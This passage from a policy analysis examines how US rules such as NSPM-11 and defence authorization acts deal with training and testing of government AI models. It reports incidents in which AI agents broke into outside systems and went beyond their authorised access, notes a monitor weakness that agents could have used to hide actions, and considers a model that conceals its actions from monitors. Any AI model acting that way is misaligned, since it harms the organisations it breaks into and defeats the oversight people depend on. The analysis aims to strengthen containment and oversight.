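OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any operation that let them use tools. It resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access and having teams of agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents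 could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

These incidents are not direct evidence about US government systems. The companies were testing or training their own models, often on tasks that rewarded hacking, and the Pentagon may use weaker models or better isolation. No one has published a comparable account of a Pentagon training run, so outsiders cannot tell whether such incidents have happened there and been kept secret.

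The closest evidence from a government body comes from Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI says the institute also found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases the testers had deliberately provided internet access, and in the OpenAI case they had not explicitly told the agents how they could use it. A government tester can evidently make the same kinds of mistakes as a company, but these cases are little evidence of how often an American agency would make them.

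### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still think that "loss of control" overstates them, because the agents had no evident goals of their own. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. Anthropic likewise found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. On this view, the companies gave very persistent software badly designed tasks, and the software looked for any way to complete them.

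The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI calls the July attack an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

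Much of the rest was ordinary bad security. Agents shared passwords, a connection that should have been closed was open, and staff let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI's staff could still shut down its agents once they decided to, and one of Anthropic's models ended its attack on its own. A system that nobody could ever stop would take much greater abilities and a series of failures that has not occurred.

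These are good arguments against treating the incidents as proof of the extreme scenario. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the July attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. There is much more evidence that the attack was a major warning shot than that it might be the last one.

But the sceptical arguments do not remove the need for control during development. Hugging Face had to repair its systems whether or not the agents had goals of their own. Developers have to test a model's full abilities before they can decide how to release it, and they often switch off its safeguards to do so. The reassuring evidence about public products concerns those safeguards, so it does not cover such tests. And if the cause was ordinary bad security, developers need good security while they train and test models,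 as would an agency that trains its own agents.

### What NSPM-11 means by controllable

In NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to adopt only AI that is designed to be controllable. This means an agency must be able to monitor both how a system runs and what it produces, and correct it when necessary. The requirement is sensible and broader than one might expect, since reading Sextant's finished reports would not be enough to meet it.

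However, the definition sets no standard for how much an agency must monitor or how quickly it must act. OpenAI could arguably have met the definition in June. Its tool detected suspicious activity, and its staff traced the activity to an evaluation that they had the power to stop but decided not to. An agency could do the same, because the definition does not specify when correction becomes necessary or who must order it.

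A related requirement, steerability, is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. The September incident suggests why agencies need both. OpenAI's training already discouraged the agent from getting around the restrictions, but someone still had to stop the run.

The duty to ensure controllability covers only AI that agencies adopt, which would not normally include a model in training. The sentence on testing is arguably wider, because it calls for measures to protect AI systems "across the national security enterprise", a term that includes agencies that develop such systems. An official could reasonably apply it to a model under test. But those measures must assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. The list does not include controllability or steerability, though reliability could partly cover them.

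The memorandum's unused definition of AI incident response would not fill the gap either. It covers degraded performance and lost data, including through malfunctions and attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face skilfully found flaws, shared work and got past defences, so their performance was not degraded in any ordinary sense. A lawyer might call this a malfunction, but the drafters seem to have had in mind systems that stop working properly.

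The White House also told agencies to "prioritize" research on technology for reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. This is useful because nobody yet has a dependable way to supervise a thousand agents. But the commitment comes with no dedicated funding, and it only covers developing better methods, so an agency could pay a university to study how to stop runaway agents and not apply the results to its own training runs.

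The published text therefore contains no clause that expressly requires an agency to keep a model under control during training or internal testing. Other rules still cover some of this work. Under ordinary cybersecurity policy, a break-in by an agent would count as a security incident. Directive 3000.09 covers the development of some autonomous weapons, and the unpublished testing methods may cover how to contain a model. But the memorandum calls for extensive testing, including a dedicated test range, without specifying what safeguards the tests must have. The July attack arose from a test meant to make OpenAI's models safer to release.

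### Who can switch a model off

The assurance pillar also covers AI systems that military or intelligence staff depend on for their missions. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or significantly modify such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

The clause benefits soldiers. Suppose Sextant helps a unit plan a route through a minefield. The supplier should not be able to shut it off during the operation because of an unpaid bill or a disagreement about the war. Nor should the supplier install an update overnight that changes how Sextant ranks dangers, even if the update is better on average, because the unit trained with the old version. Closing the supplier's remote access also prevents an enemy who breaks into the supplier from using that access. For Claude Gov, the clause would have changed little, since Judge Lin found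 that Anthropic already could not alter a deployed model remotely.

The original wording leaves unclear whether the phrase about approval applies to everything in the list or only to modifying the system. On the wider reading, an agency could let a supplier keep an emergency switch that works only with official approval, while the narrower reading would rule out any switch. Nguyen and Horowitz support the wider reading, since Nguyen describes the demand as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without the government's approval. The drafters probably meant the wider reading, and it makes more practical sense.

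Either way, the government becomes responsible for shutting down its copies of a model, which a commercial customer can usually leave to the supplier. When OpenAI understood what its research model had done, it locked down the weights, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and operation of that model and others derived from it. A company could not do this to copies running on the Pentagon's machines, so someone in government would have to find each one and turn it off.

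An administrator can easily stop one copy of Sextant by shutting down its machines, but deciding to do so is harder. Suppose the company behind Sextant's base model discovers that the model sometimes conceals its actions from monitors. Twenty offices are using Sextant, and one is in the middle of a rescue. The published memorandum does not require the company to warn them, though the company's contract might, and it does not name an official who can order all twenty to stop. Each commander is responsible for lawful use, but a commander who has seen nothing wrong may reasonably keep using a working tool despite a stranger's warning. The NSA director's power to issue emergency cybersecurity directives might be enough if the fault threatened a network, but its drafters were thinking about cyber threats in general and probably not about a model that hides its actions.

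Repairing a model takes longer than stopping it. Engineers may have to retrain it, test the new version and distribute it, and the people who understand the original training usually work for the supplier. The clause lets them help as long as the government knows and approves. But if the Pentagon tuned the weights itself, the supplier may be unable to reproduce the fault, and its engineers may lack the clearances to see the data that caused it.

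The White House's policy of buying from several companies offers some protection, since an office can switch to another supplier's model while it waits. This works for summarising documents but less well for Sextant, because the replacement would not have been trained on the same classified reports. Nguyen expects the memorandum's standard to make a system "severable the moment it goes wrong", but an office without an adequate substitute will be slow to stop using the system.

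The clause probably does not apply while Sextant is in training, because nobody yet depends on it for a mission. A supplier's engineers could then keep the power to stop a run, if their contract allowed it. Stopping the model at that point would also cause the least disruption, because the Pentagon would lose some computing time but no tool that soldiers were using.

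## Whether rules built around use can reach frontier-scale hazards

Stopping a model costs least during training, yet the published rules leave that decision to whoever runs the project. This is one example of a wider problem. A frontier-scale hazard is severe harm that follows from a model's general capabilities and not from one application, such as theft of its weights or loss of control. The argument that use-based rules miss these hazards runs as follows:

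1. Under a use-based rule, an agency's duties begin when it has a defined use for a model.
2. Some frontier-scale hazards can arise before a model has a defined use, or whatever its use is.
3. A duty that has not begun cannot prevent anything.
4. Therefore, rules on use alone miss those hazards.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each can be challenged, and the claim about duties that have not begun is too strong as stated.

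### Defining "use" to include training

Officials could make duties begin earlier by defining "use" to include training and internal testing. This would stretch the word only slightly, since engineers who fine-tune an open-weight model are using it. The White House asked for a policy on "governance of AI use in national security systems" but did not define "use", so the officials writing the policy could cover Sextant's tuning run on a classified network without a new presidential order.

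A wider definition would achieve little by itself, because the usual safeguards check whether a system suits its purpose, and the purpose of a training run may be to find out what the model can do. A reviewer would need to ask other questions, such as which abilities the model might gain, which networks it can reach and who will stop it. A policy that requires answers to those questions is a development rule, even if its title refers to use.

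Congress, by contrast, recently exempted some undeployed systems from an assessment requirement. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess all its "major" AI systems. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), which reproduces the text, a major system must have at least 500 users a year and affect an important information system. The definition excludes any system that the Pentagon has not deployed and uses solely for "research, development, testing, or evaluation".

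Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, argue that these exclusions may cover the frontier of the Pentagon's own work, where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest. They also point out that the most powerful systems might have very few users. This criticism is fair, but Section 1533 does address development. It creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, that must produce "governance structures" for developing and testing models by 1 June 2027. Congress left the content of those structures to the team but told it to base the level of each assessment on the risk of the "ultimate use case".

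Senator Gillibrand's bill on military AI has a similar limit. According to the U.S. Senate text, it would require an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve certain high-consequence applications before "operational deployment", a term that excludes testing and training in a controlled environment. If an agent escaped during a test, a lawyer could argue that the environment had not been controlled and that the team had therefore needed approval, but that argument would come too late to prevent the escape.

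### Whether most harm comes from use

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 show that harm can occur during testing. A thief can also steal a model before anyone uses it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, thinks the danger of a runaway AI breaking into websites applies to the Pentagon as much as to any other organisation, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. He offered no evidence of such an incident inside the Pentagon, and none is public, but an ordinary government model could have the same problem.

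A more serious objection is that qualified reviewers are scarce, and a department might save more people by having them check uses. Most of the harm that military AI does today probably comes from use, such as a wrong name on a target list or a false accusation against a traveller.

The comparison depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose one group of reviewers could prevent 20 errors a year by checking uses, and each error would have seriously harmed five people. That would spare 100 people. If the same group checked development instead, it might cut the yearly chance of a disaster harming 50,000 people from 0.3% to 0.1%. The expected benefit would be

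(0.003 − 0.001) × 50,000 = 100 people.

The two options come out equal, but a slight change in the guess about disasters would favor one over the other. The rate of ordinary errors is easier to estimate because officials can count past ones. This is a good reason to keep reviewers on present uses, but it does not show that a department can neglect development. Some development work, such as isolating a test network, needs engineers who would not be reviewing target lists anyway.

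### Conditions that reach backwards

Rules on use can affect how developers build models if developers expect those rules in advance. For example, an agency could refuse to use any model whose developer cannot show how it trained the model and protected the weights. The developer would then have to keep records from the start. Congress has already moved in this direction by requiring the assessment framework in Section 1533 to include requirements for documenting how developers made their models.

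The White House also gave agencies leverage over suppliers through NSPM-11, which directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its four pillars. The administration evidently had limits on military use in mind, but assurance is one of the pillars, so an agency could plausibly apply the clause to a supplier that repeatedly refused to show that its models were secure and controllable.

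How well this works depends on how much the developer wants the sale. Suppose good records and security cost a company $3 million, and the company thinks that without them it has a 25% chance of losing a $40 million contract. The expected loss is $10 million, so the precautions are worth their cost.

Now suppose a government research team sees a 5% chance that any office will ever adopt its model. If an office does, there is again a 25% chance of refusal, which would mean $4 million of repeated work. The expected loss is

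0.05 × 0.25 × $4 million = $50,000.

The team would have little financial reason to spend even $100,000 on containment, although its experiment might be the more dangerous of the two. OpenAI's main research model in the July attack was a similar case, since the company never planned to release it.

Officials also have to be willing to reject a model. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 AI strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". An official following that memo would find it hard to reject a capable model over missing paperwork, especially one the Pentagon had already spent money building. Even if officials did reject a model, that would not recover stolen weights or undo a break-in.

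So the third premise should be the weaker claim that a duty can prevent harm before it takes effect only if people expect it to apply, care about the consequences and act in time. These conditions may hold for a company selling to the Pentagon but are much less likely to hold for an internal experiment.

### Four cases

Agencies also have duties from outside the use-based rules, mainly on security, so the argument's conclusion about "rules on use alone" does not cover all their obligations. The practical test is when a duty first applies to a particular project and when anyone must check what the model can do, which the table shows for the published US rules.

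| Case | First duty of any kind | First duty to check the model's behaviour | What could happen before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model bought and run unchanged | At the contract, which must prevent outsiders from disabling the system | When the agency adopts it | Theft from the developer; flaws that enter during training |
| Sextant, tuned on classified reports | At the start of work, when bans on certain purposes and the rules on secrets apply | When an office adopts it, after tuning | Loss of refusals; theft by an insider |
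| A cyber agent built in-house | At the start of work, when the bans and network security rules apply | When a unit adopts it | Escape from the test network |
| A frontier-scale run on government hardware | Before the run, when officials buy and authorise the computers | When an office adopts the model, if one ever does | Theft or loss of control during a two-month run |

Problems are most likely to be caught in a model that an agency buys. The developer may already have duties under California's law, the agency can compare suppliers, and other customers may find faults before the agency does. If 500 people use the model on an important system, the Pentagon must also assess it under Section 1533, though not until January 2028.

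For Sextant, the early duties mostly protect the classified reports. They will do a fair amount to prevent theft, regardless of the model's capabilities, but they do not require anyone to check whether tuning has made Sextant willing to help with a chemical weapon.

The cyber agent is the clearest example of the problem. Directive 3000.09 leaves out cyber capabilities, and an agent with 30 expert operators would fall far below the 500-user threshold. Gillibrand's bill treats "cyber operations" as a use. It would require very senior approval if the agent was likely to cause effects outside the Pentagon's own systems, but only before deployment, even though an agent built to break into networks already uses that dangerous ability during testing.

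Nobody could start the frontier-scale run without attracting some attention. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called the plan for funding projects such as the Pentagon's $46 billion of AI infrastructure "risky and uncoordinated". They were objecting to the budget method rather than to AI itself. A committee can approve a data center without deciding what the Pentagon may train there.

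The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Existing duties begin early enough to cover much of the risk of theft, but they do not require anyone to look for dangerous abilities until an office wants the model, and they barely address containing a model while engineers train and test it.

### How the state restrains its nuclear and biological work

The US government restrains some of its own dangerous work before that work has any operational use. Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens are the most useful comparisons because both fields involve secrecy and the risk of severe accidents, and the government does development work itself in both.

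| Regime | Trigger | Reviewer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon systems | Before a system enters service, and after major changes | Safety specialists from the Pentagon and the Energy Department | A safety study and approved operating rules |
| Plants and laboratories that make nuclear weapons | Design of a new facility, then its operation | An outside safety board | Recommendations, with a reply from the energy secretary |
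| Listed pathogens and toxins | Possession, use or transfer | The health or agriculture department | Registration, inventory and reports of theft, loss or release |
| High-risk experiments on pathogens | A research proposal, before funding | The laboratory's own committee and the funding agency | A risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk |

Nuclear weapons have to meet numerical safety limits. If the explosive in a warhead detonates at any one point, as could happen in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Engineers can design to that figure and test many of the parts. No comparable figure exists for the chance that an AI agent will leave its sandbox, and nobody yet knows how to show that an agent meets one.

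Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after years of safety problems at weapons plants. Its members, up to five, review the design of a new plant before construction, inspect existing plants and send recommendations to the energy secretary. The secretary may reject a recommendation but must respond publicly, leaving out classified details. By law, the board does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but it may see the secret information about them that it needs for its work.

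This model answers part of the objection based on presidential authority, because the board cannot close a plant or overrule the president. Its influence comes from seeing the evidence and requiring a senior official to reply, so it depends on access to information. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the board's dealings with the department's facilities, and Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's right to information.

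Rules on pathogens come closer to a development rule. A laboratory must register before it possesses any of the listed "select agents", such as the Ebola virus, whatever it plans to do with them. The regulations expressly count federal agencies as "persons", so they cover the Pentagon. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency, stopped work on these pathogens at the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, partly because of problems with how the laboratory decontaminated waste water. The laboratory began to resume the work that November.

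Registration does not guarantee safety. For more than a decade, an Army laboratory at Dugway in Utah shipped live anthrax spores that its staff believed they had killed with radiation. The laboratory was registered and open to inspection the whole time. A private laboratory discovered the error in 2015, when it found that its samples could grow. A test for AI could fail in the same way if every office relied on a flawed procedure for showing that a model was harmless.

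The review of high-risk experiments is less settled. A 2024 policy required laboratories to consider the likely results of certain research in advance, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and to suspend funding for some of the most dangerous work in the meantime. Reviewers have to predict whether an experiment will make a virus more transmissible, which is about as hard as predicting what an AI model will learn.

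Both comparisons fail in important ways. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count vials, but copying a file leaves the original in place and may leave no sign. The list of dangerous pathogens changes slowly, while a team may produce dozens of versions of Sextant in a week. The government also controls nearly all work on nuclear weapons, but a company supplied much of what makes Sextant powerful. A registration rule for models would therefore need to cover projects and places where people store weights, with an entry for each version that leaves the team. Registering every intermediate file would make the dangerous ones hard to find.

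### Capability triggers and approval before training

A capability trigger imposes a duty when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, whatever its owner wants it for. The June 2026 executive order applies one to private models, using the NSA's cyber benchmarks. Gillibrand's bill comes close, because it would let the defence secretary designate frontier models based partly on their capability. The obvious extension is to run the NSA's tests on government models too.

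The cost is mostly the time of people who know how to test models, and more tests do not remove all the doubt. If a model fails at 200 separate attempts to break into a system, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (statisticians estimate the upper limit, at 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of attempts). An agent that succeeds 1.5% of the time and tries 100 times will get in at least once with a probability of

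1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

Officials should therefore not remove the sandbox just because tests find no danger. Results that show danger are more informative, and officials could use them to set the level of security and supervision. Repeated tests delay a handover, so the objection about speed has some force here.

The argument for requiring approval before a large training run is that tests come too late if a model causes harm during training. The nearest US precedent for such approval is the review of autonomous weapons before formal development. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much broader measure, a pause in advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. None of the main bills on military AI appears to require the Pentagon to approve its own training runs in advance.

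Approval would be affordable for runs of this size because there would be few of them. If 50,000 chips cost $2.5 billion and last four years, each day costs about $1.7 million. If the chips stood idle, a two-week review would waste about $24 million, or 1% of their price, but they could process ordinary queries or run simulations in the meantime. The approving official should decide in advance which events will end the run, since OpenAI's staff lost time in September deciding whether to stop theirs. Review would be much more burdensome for small tuning runs, and a compute threshold would rightly exempt most of them.

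Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, would probably object to the delay. He said in September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" to competition with China, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He was rejecting a general slowdown in AI, and his argument is weaker against a two-week review of the government's own largest runs. A model that breaks into other military systems, or that China steals, would not help the United States compete. But reviews tend to grow, so an approval rule should give officials a deadline.

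The president could order such a review immediately. If Congress required one, the White House might object that it interferes with the president's powers as commander in chief. That objection would be strongest against a rule on wartime operations. A rule on how the Pentagon builds a tool would be easier to defend, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise, fund and make rules for armies.

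### Security levels and reports of incidents

RAND's five security levels offer a way to match the protection of a model's weights to its capabilities, and Thiergart and colleagues have already drafted a standard for the highest level. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 of a recent defence act directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The center could adopt RAND's levels in that guidance, and a test of a model's capabilities could determine which level it needs.

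The highest security levels are expensive and slow down researchers, who may have to work in special buildings on machines that do not allow copying. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress has told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security requirements for contractors against how much they would slow AI development. That approach seems right for a weak model. Secrecy is not a reason to oppose security levels, since people who want to keep secrets usually want stronger security. Security levels would do less about a model that misbehaves on its own, although a network that is hard to copy files from is also harder for a model to escape.

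Incident reporting has the most support. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a programme to track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities that arise from "development, testing, procurement, fielding, or operation" within the Pentagon. Because this list includes testing, the programme would cover a model's escape during a test even if the model never had a user.

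Gillibrand's more detailed definition of an incident includes a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, tampering with training data, and "unauthorized autonomous action" that poses a significant risk. Credible evidence of an attempt to steal weights also counts, so staff would not have to wait for a successful theft. The definition could cover what happens while a contractor trains a model, because it applies to contracts for training and fine-tuning.

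Similar proposals exist for private companies. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force is reportedly chartered to examine whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

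Reporting is less burdensome than the other remedies, but a spy who obtained the reports could learn where the weaknesses are, so the sensitive ones need a secure network and a small readership. Staff may also keep quiet if a report could end their careers, so the rule should treat early, honest reporting more leniently than concealment. Reporting cannot prevent the first accident but may prevent another. OpenAI had several warnings before July, and an outside office that saw them together might have recognised the pattern sooner.

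### A reviewer with a clearance

All these remedies work better if somebody outside the project checks them. In his article with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former responsible AI officer, says he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation as part of writing NSPM-11's assurance system into law. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, supports a larger role for outside auditors, with officials able to check compliance. He told CNBC that the government would not simply take companies' word for the safety of their models, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Kupor was discussing companies, but the same reasoning applies to a Pentagon office that has checked its own model.

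An existing organisation could be the reviewer. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge new weapons. The Senate committee's defence bill would have that office check that autonomous systems work against adversaries who adapt. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request cut the office's funding by two thirds. The Senate bill would also set up a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review. Some testing by users is sensible, but it can't replace testing by a reviewer who is free to report results they don't like.

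Energy Department laboratories could examine the Pentagon's models, and NSA specialists could examine the Energy Department's. Biological regulators already have a similar arrangement, in which agriculture officials inspect the CDC's own laboratories' work on listed pathogens. This would give each model a reviewer who already has a clearance and does not answer to the people who built it.

A separate board would be more independent. The nuclear safety board has recently cost a little over $40 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $46 billion the Pentagon wants for AI infrastructure. Congress could create a similar board through the annual defence bill, since the Senate's version already includes provisions on the nuclear board, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The hard part would be finding enough people who understand frontier models, can get a clearance and will accept a government salary.

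A board that only makes recommendations would leave the president's authority intact, but it could be easy to ignore. Trump has removed members of several independent boards, and any president can weaken one by leaving seats empty. The board's findings should therefore go directly to congressional committees, so that Congress still receives them if there is a dispute inside the executive branch.

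### Waivers

Any rule strict enough to make a difference will need exceptions, particularly in a war, so it is important that they are documented and temporary. Waivers under the 2024 framework lasted up to a year, and the officer who granted one had to give written reasons.

The published text of NSPM-11 includes only one kind of waiver, which lets an agency keep working for up to a year with a supplier whose contract it would otherwise have to end. The White House requires "appropriate risk mitigation measures and enhanced oversight" in such cases, and the head of the agency must personally report the exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. A commander who skips tests on a new model does not need a waiver under the memorandum, because it has no detailed testing rule.

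Congress has been stricter about autonomous weapons. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any waiver of Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the system and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09.

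Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not clearly have to notify Congress again if it extends a waiver past its expected end. They suggest requiring an update, as well as regular reports on waivers with no end date. The same design would suit exceptions from a rule on training runs. A team with an urgent need could start without the full review, but someone would have to sign for it and explain the decision within a month.

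### Inspectors general

Inspectors general can enter classified programmes, demand documents and interview staff. They could check whether a team kept Sextant's training logs, whether anyone tested the model after tuning, and how many copies exist. They are less suited to judging whether a test was scientifically adequate, unless they hire people with that skill.

Inspectors general also have limited access. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, including intelligence and operational plans, if the secretary considers it necessary for national security. The secretary must then notify Congress, which makes the power harder to abuse in secret. Political pressure may be the greater problem. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice that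 the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

Michael Horowitz says of NSPM-11 that a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that the present White House does (Nguyen and Horowitz). This is a reason to put the main duties in a statute, though a statute would also need officials willing to enforce it.

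### The steering committee and Congress

In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress required the Pentagon to set up one body that could deal with the whole problem, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists its full membership and duties. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it, and its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and several under secretaries.

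The committee must write a policy on evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, up to artificial general intelligence. The act does not define artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The committee must also study whether people can override advanced AI, and propose technical and policy safeguards. Most of its duties concern adoption, but the phrase "governance, and risk mitigation" is broad enough to let the members address the Pentagon's own training runs if they choose.

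The committee may not have done much so far. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that it existed, although the Pentagon was not required to announce it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans. The act gives the committee no staff or money of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and could easily delegate the work to subordinates who lack the authority to settle disagreements.

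The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. That will be outsiders' best chance to learn whether senior officials regard in-house training as a separate risk. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to Trump. If that period began with the announcement on 4 October, its findings should arrive at about the same time. Emil Michael sits on both bodies and could make sure that any duties the White House proposes for companies have an equivalent at the Pentagon, though nothing he has said publicly suggests that he plans to.

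The steering committee runs until 31 December 2027 but has no reports due after January of that year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that it will waste those 11 months and urge Congress to use hearings and letters to keep it working. The team under Section 1533 will be easier to monitor, since the defence secretary must brief the congressional committees within 30 days of each milestone.

Congress has stronger methods for when officials ignore it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's bill limits some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could likewise limit travel until officials issue a missing test standard, or withhold part of the money for new computers until the Pentagon explains how it will contain the models it trains on them. Such conditions penalize officials without affecting soldiers, so they are easier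 to defend in a vote.

Members of Congress still have to find out what is happening. Most would need help from technical staff with high clearances to judge a secret training run, and an agency can answer a vague question truthfully without revealing much. Contractors are another source, but Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that Trump recently directed federal contractors to notify the White House about requests from Congress and work with it on those requests. A company that depends on government contracts may become more cautious about what it tells a committee. Compulsory incident reports would help because Congress would not have to know which question to ask.

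Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A new cross-party AI caucus in the House also plans to gather information quickly when AI systems malfunction. It can use its members' contacts in intelligence and industry but, as a caucus, cannot compel testimony.

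The most immediate opportunity is the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The House committee's text includes the incident programme and a framework for deploying new models faster. It would also require updated rules for both weapons that choose their own targets and AI that influences decisions about force. The Senate committee's text would require ways for operators to supervise and stop autonomous systems, and a repository of failures and near misses. Neither version appears to include a general duty to test or contain government models during training.

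In July, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its version. Negotiators were still working on a final bill in the autumn, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, and at the start of December lawmakers were trying to add new controls on chip exports. The incident programme could survive, since both committees support some form of reporting, but negotiators could drop the wording about development and testing. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members arrive in January.
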